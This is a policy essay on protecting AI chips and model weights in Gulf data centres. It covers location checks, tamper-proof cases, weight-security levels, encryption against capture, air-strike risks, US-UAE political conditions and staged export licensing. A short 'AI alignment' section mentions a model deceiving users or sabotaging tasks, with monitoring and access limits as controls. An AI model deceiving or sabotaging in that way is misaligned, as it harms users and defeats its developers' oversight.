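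A cheat could also copy the key into another device that stays in Abu Dhabi. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing the chip and a small supervising processor inside a tamper-proof case. If someone tries to open it, the case wipes the keys and could also burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The supervising processor could stop the chip if the chip fails the location check or misses a software update, which might be due every three months. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure.

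A simpler measure would be a register of who owns each chip, backed by random inspections, which Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for owners to track their chips. The UAE rule doesn't require any of these checks.

### Protecting model files

A model's weights are easier to steal than chips because a thief can copy them without removing anything. In 2024 RAND set out five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

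| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled hackers who take easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company yet met SL3. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but there appears to be no public rating for any Gulf site. A developer aiming for SL5 also has to consider whether the host state's own intelligence service could get in, since local guards offer little protection against their own government.

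Limiting how fast data can leave the building slows a thief. Copying out a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second but nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the operator a chance to notice. But the same limit would trap the developer's own files in a war. A 14-terabyte training checkpoint would take about 130 days to send abroad over the slow link, compared with 19 minutes over the fast one. The developer can protect against both theft and loss by keeping a fast, encrypted link that connects only to its backup site and limiting all other connections.

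### If an enemy captures or bombs the site

Most of these measures are designed to stop thieves and smugglers, and they work less well against an army. If soldiers captured a campus and left the chips in their racks, a location check would not detect the capture, because the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi. Requiring regular software updates would help more, because the captor could run the chips only until the next update was due. If updates were due every three months, the captor could still have time to finish a training run. The tamper response wouldn't help unless the captor opened the cases, and Petrie and colleagues deliberately leave out a remote trigger because a hacker could use it too.

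The operator's best protection against capture is probably encryption. If the weights are stored encrypted and the operator can delete the local keys from abroad, it can make the files useless within seconds. It can't do that after losing contact with the site, so staff there also need authority to delete the keys. The developer needs spare copies of the keys somewhere safe.

Location checks and security levels do not limit the damage if a drone hits the site. Encryption can still help protect the data afterwards, when firefighters, builders and salvage crews have access to the drives.

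Some of these measures could make the effects of a strike worse. If chips must connect to a distant server to have their location verified, cutting the cables stops even undamaged chips from working. A blast might also set off the tamper sensors and permanently disable chips that had survived it. An owner in an exposed region should ask about both risks before accepting such hardware, and could arrange for inspectors to deliver updates by hand when the network is down.

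### Political alignment and the chip bargain

Governments also attach political conditions to chips. The Straits Times reports that, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In May 2025 the White House said the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Responsible Statecraft, which calls the arrangement a "loyalty test", reports that G42 and Humain also had to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

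Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies, or they must apply to keep their approval. BIS justified the UAE's better treatment partly by its status as a Major Defense Partner and its promises to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In the rule, BIS also credits the country with a "key role" in advancing US interests during the war with Iran.

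The investment side of the deal gives Emirati owners some protection against war, because their assets in Texas are out of Iran's range. It doesn't help their customers in Abu Dhabi unless the American site has spare capacity for them.

The main technology pact is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 with allies including Japan and South Korea. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. The members plan to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. They also pledge to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from undue access or control by rival countries, which concerns ownership, investment and spying. Pax Silica is a political declaration and does not promise interceptors, so a developer would need to look for those in the defence agreements.

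A country's political alignment can make an attack more or less likely. But once a drone is on its way, alignment matters only if it has brought the country weapons and crews that can stop the drone.

### AI alignment

AI alignment addresses a different kind of failure, harmful behaviour by the model itself. A model might deceive its users or sabotage a task while all the hardware works perfectly. Guards, thick roofs and interceptors can't correct that, though an operator that controls the building can at least switch the machines off. Alignment also doesn't protect a data centre from a missile. A developer has to pay for both physical security and alignment, and success in one isn't evidence of success in the other.

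### Which measure addresses which danger

| Danger | Main measures | Measures that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips to a forbidden buyer | Licences, inspections, location checks | Air defence |
| Remote misuse by a forbidden customer | Customer checks, limits on remote access | Guards, location checks |
| Theft of chips or model files | Guards, access control, encryption, staff vetting | Air defence |
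| Seizure by an army or the host state | Military defence, deletion of keys, chips that need regular updates | Private guards |
| Destruction | Air defence, hardening, dispersal, copies elsewhere | Export controls, encryption |
| A model acting against its developers' aims | AI alignment, monitoring, limits on what the model can reach | Guards, hardening, chip licences |

A government or company that reports progress on "AI security" may be addressing only one row of this table. "Rigorous security requirements" in a chip licence could fully cover the first three rows without making the building any harder to destroy.

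### Where the measures affect each other

Licences can improve physical security. BIS could refuse chips to a site without guards, cameras and a fence around its substation, and applicants to the 2024 programme had to answer questions about site security before they were approved. The same power would let BIS require a spare transformer or shielding for the cooling plant, but it has apparently never used a chip licence to do so.

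Licensing chips for a site also raises the value of what a strike could destroy. The $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would be worth much less without its chips. After a strike, export rules affect how quickly the site recovers. Amazon can replace AI chips in the UAE without a licence but would normally need one for Bahrain. If G42's approval lapsed in April, its suppliers could have to wait for permission before sending replacements.

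That dependence gives the United States leverage, because Washington can withhold the next shipment if a buyer breaks its promises. It also has some control over chips already exported, because it could order an American company that runs them to stop serving a particular customer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as involving AI, the American-operated share of value was 56%.

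These percentages are rough because the data ends in 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Legal control depends on someone at the site obeying the order. It would work well against an operator that rented chips to a forbidden customer, less well against a host state that had taken over the control room, and not at all against an invading army.

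The host state also gains leverage. Once American companies have thousands of staff and billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi, the US government has another reason to help defend it.

### The case for and against large exports

Supporters of large chip exports to the Gulf argue that Gulf states will build AI data centres anyway, and that it is better for them to use American chips under American rules than Chinese ones. The deal with the UAE shows that the United States can win real concessions in exchange for chips. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. American companies will also use much of the new capacity, as Humain's unnamed customer plans to do.

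The argument about Chinese chips is strong only if China has enough good ones to sell, but the argument about influence holds either way, because the United States can't withhold future shipments from a country it already refuses to supply.

Opponents worry most about diversion and remote use. Chips in the Gulf are harder to inspect than chips in Texas, and a customer's true owner can be hard to trace. Some also doubt that Washington grants access purely on security grounds. The July rule provides for favourable review of server and semiconductor sales involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the risks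 to national security.

The risk of destruction gets less attention in this debate, and the expected loss is a fairly weak reason to refuse exports. The withdrawn draft would have added conditions at 200,000 chips, which would cost about $8 billion in racks. In the earlier example, a site has a 20% chance of being hit in a year of war, and a hit destroys 15% of its value. At those rates, a year of war would destroy an average of 6,000 of the 200,000 chips. If a hit also shut down the other 170,000 for six months, the average additional loss would equal 17,000 chips sitting idle for a year, so more computing would be lost to the outage than to the damage.

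For the United States that is a modest loss, and the owner would bear most of the cost. It would be more serious if an American developer had no spare capacity elsewhere and relied on those chips for a service that hospitals or the armed forces needed.

There is a good case for licensing large exports in stages, with each stage depending on conditions at the site as well as on the customers. BIS could release the next batch once the operator had shielded its cooling plant, separated its power feeds and shown it could restore its most important services in another region. These conditions would delay some sales, and a buyer might complain that Washington wanted protection against a war it had helped to start. But the owner would get a more robust site, and the United States would lose fewer scarce chips in a strike. BIS could try this by April 2027 if G42 has not become an American company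 and has to apply again.
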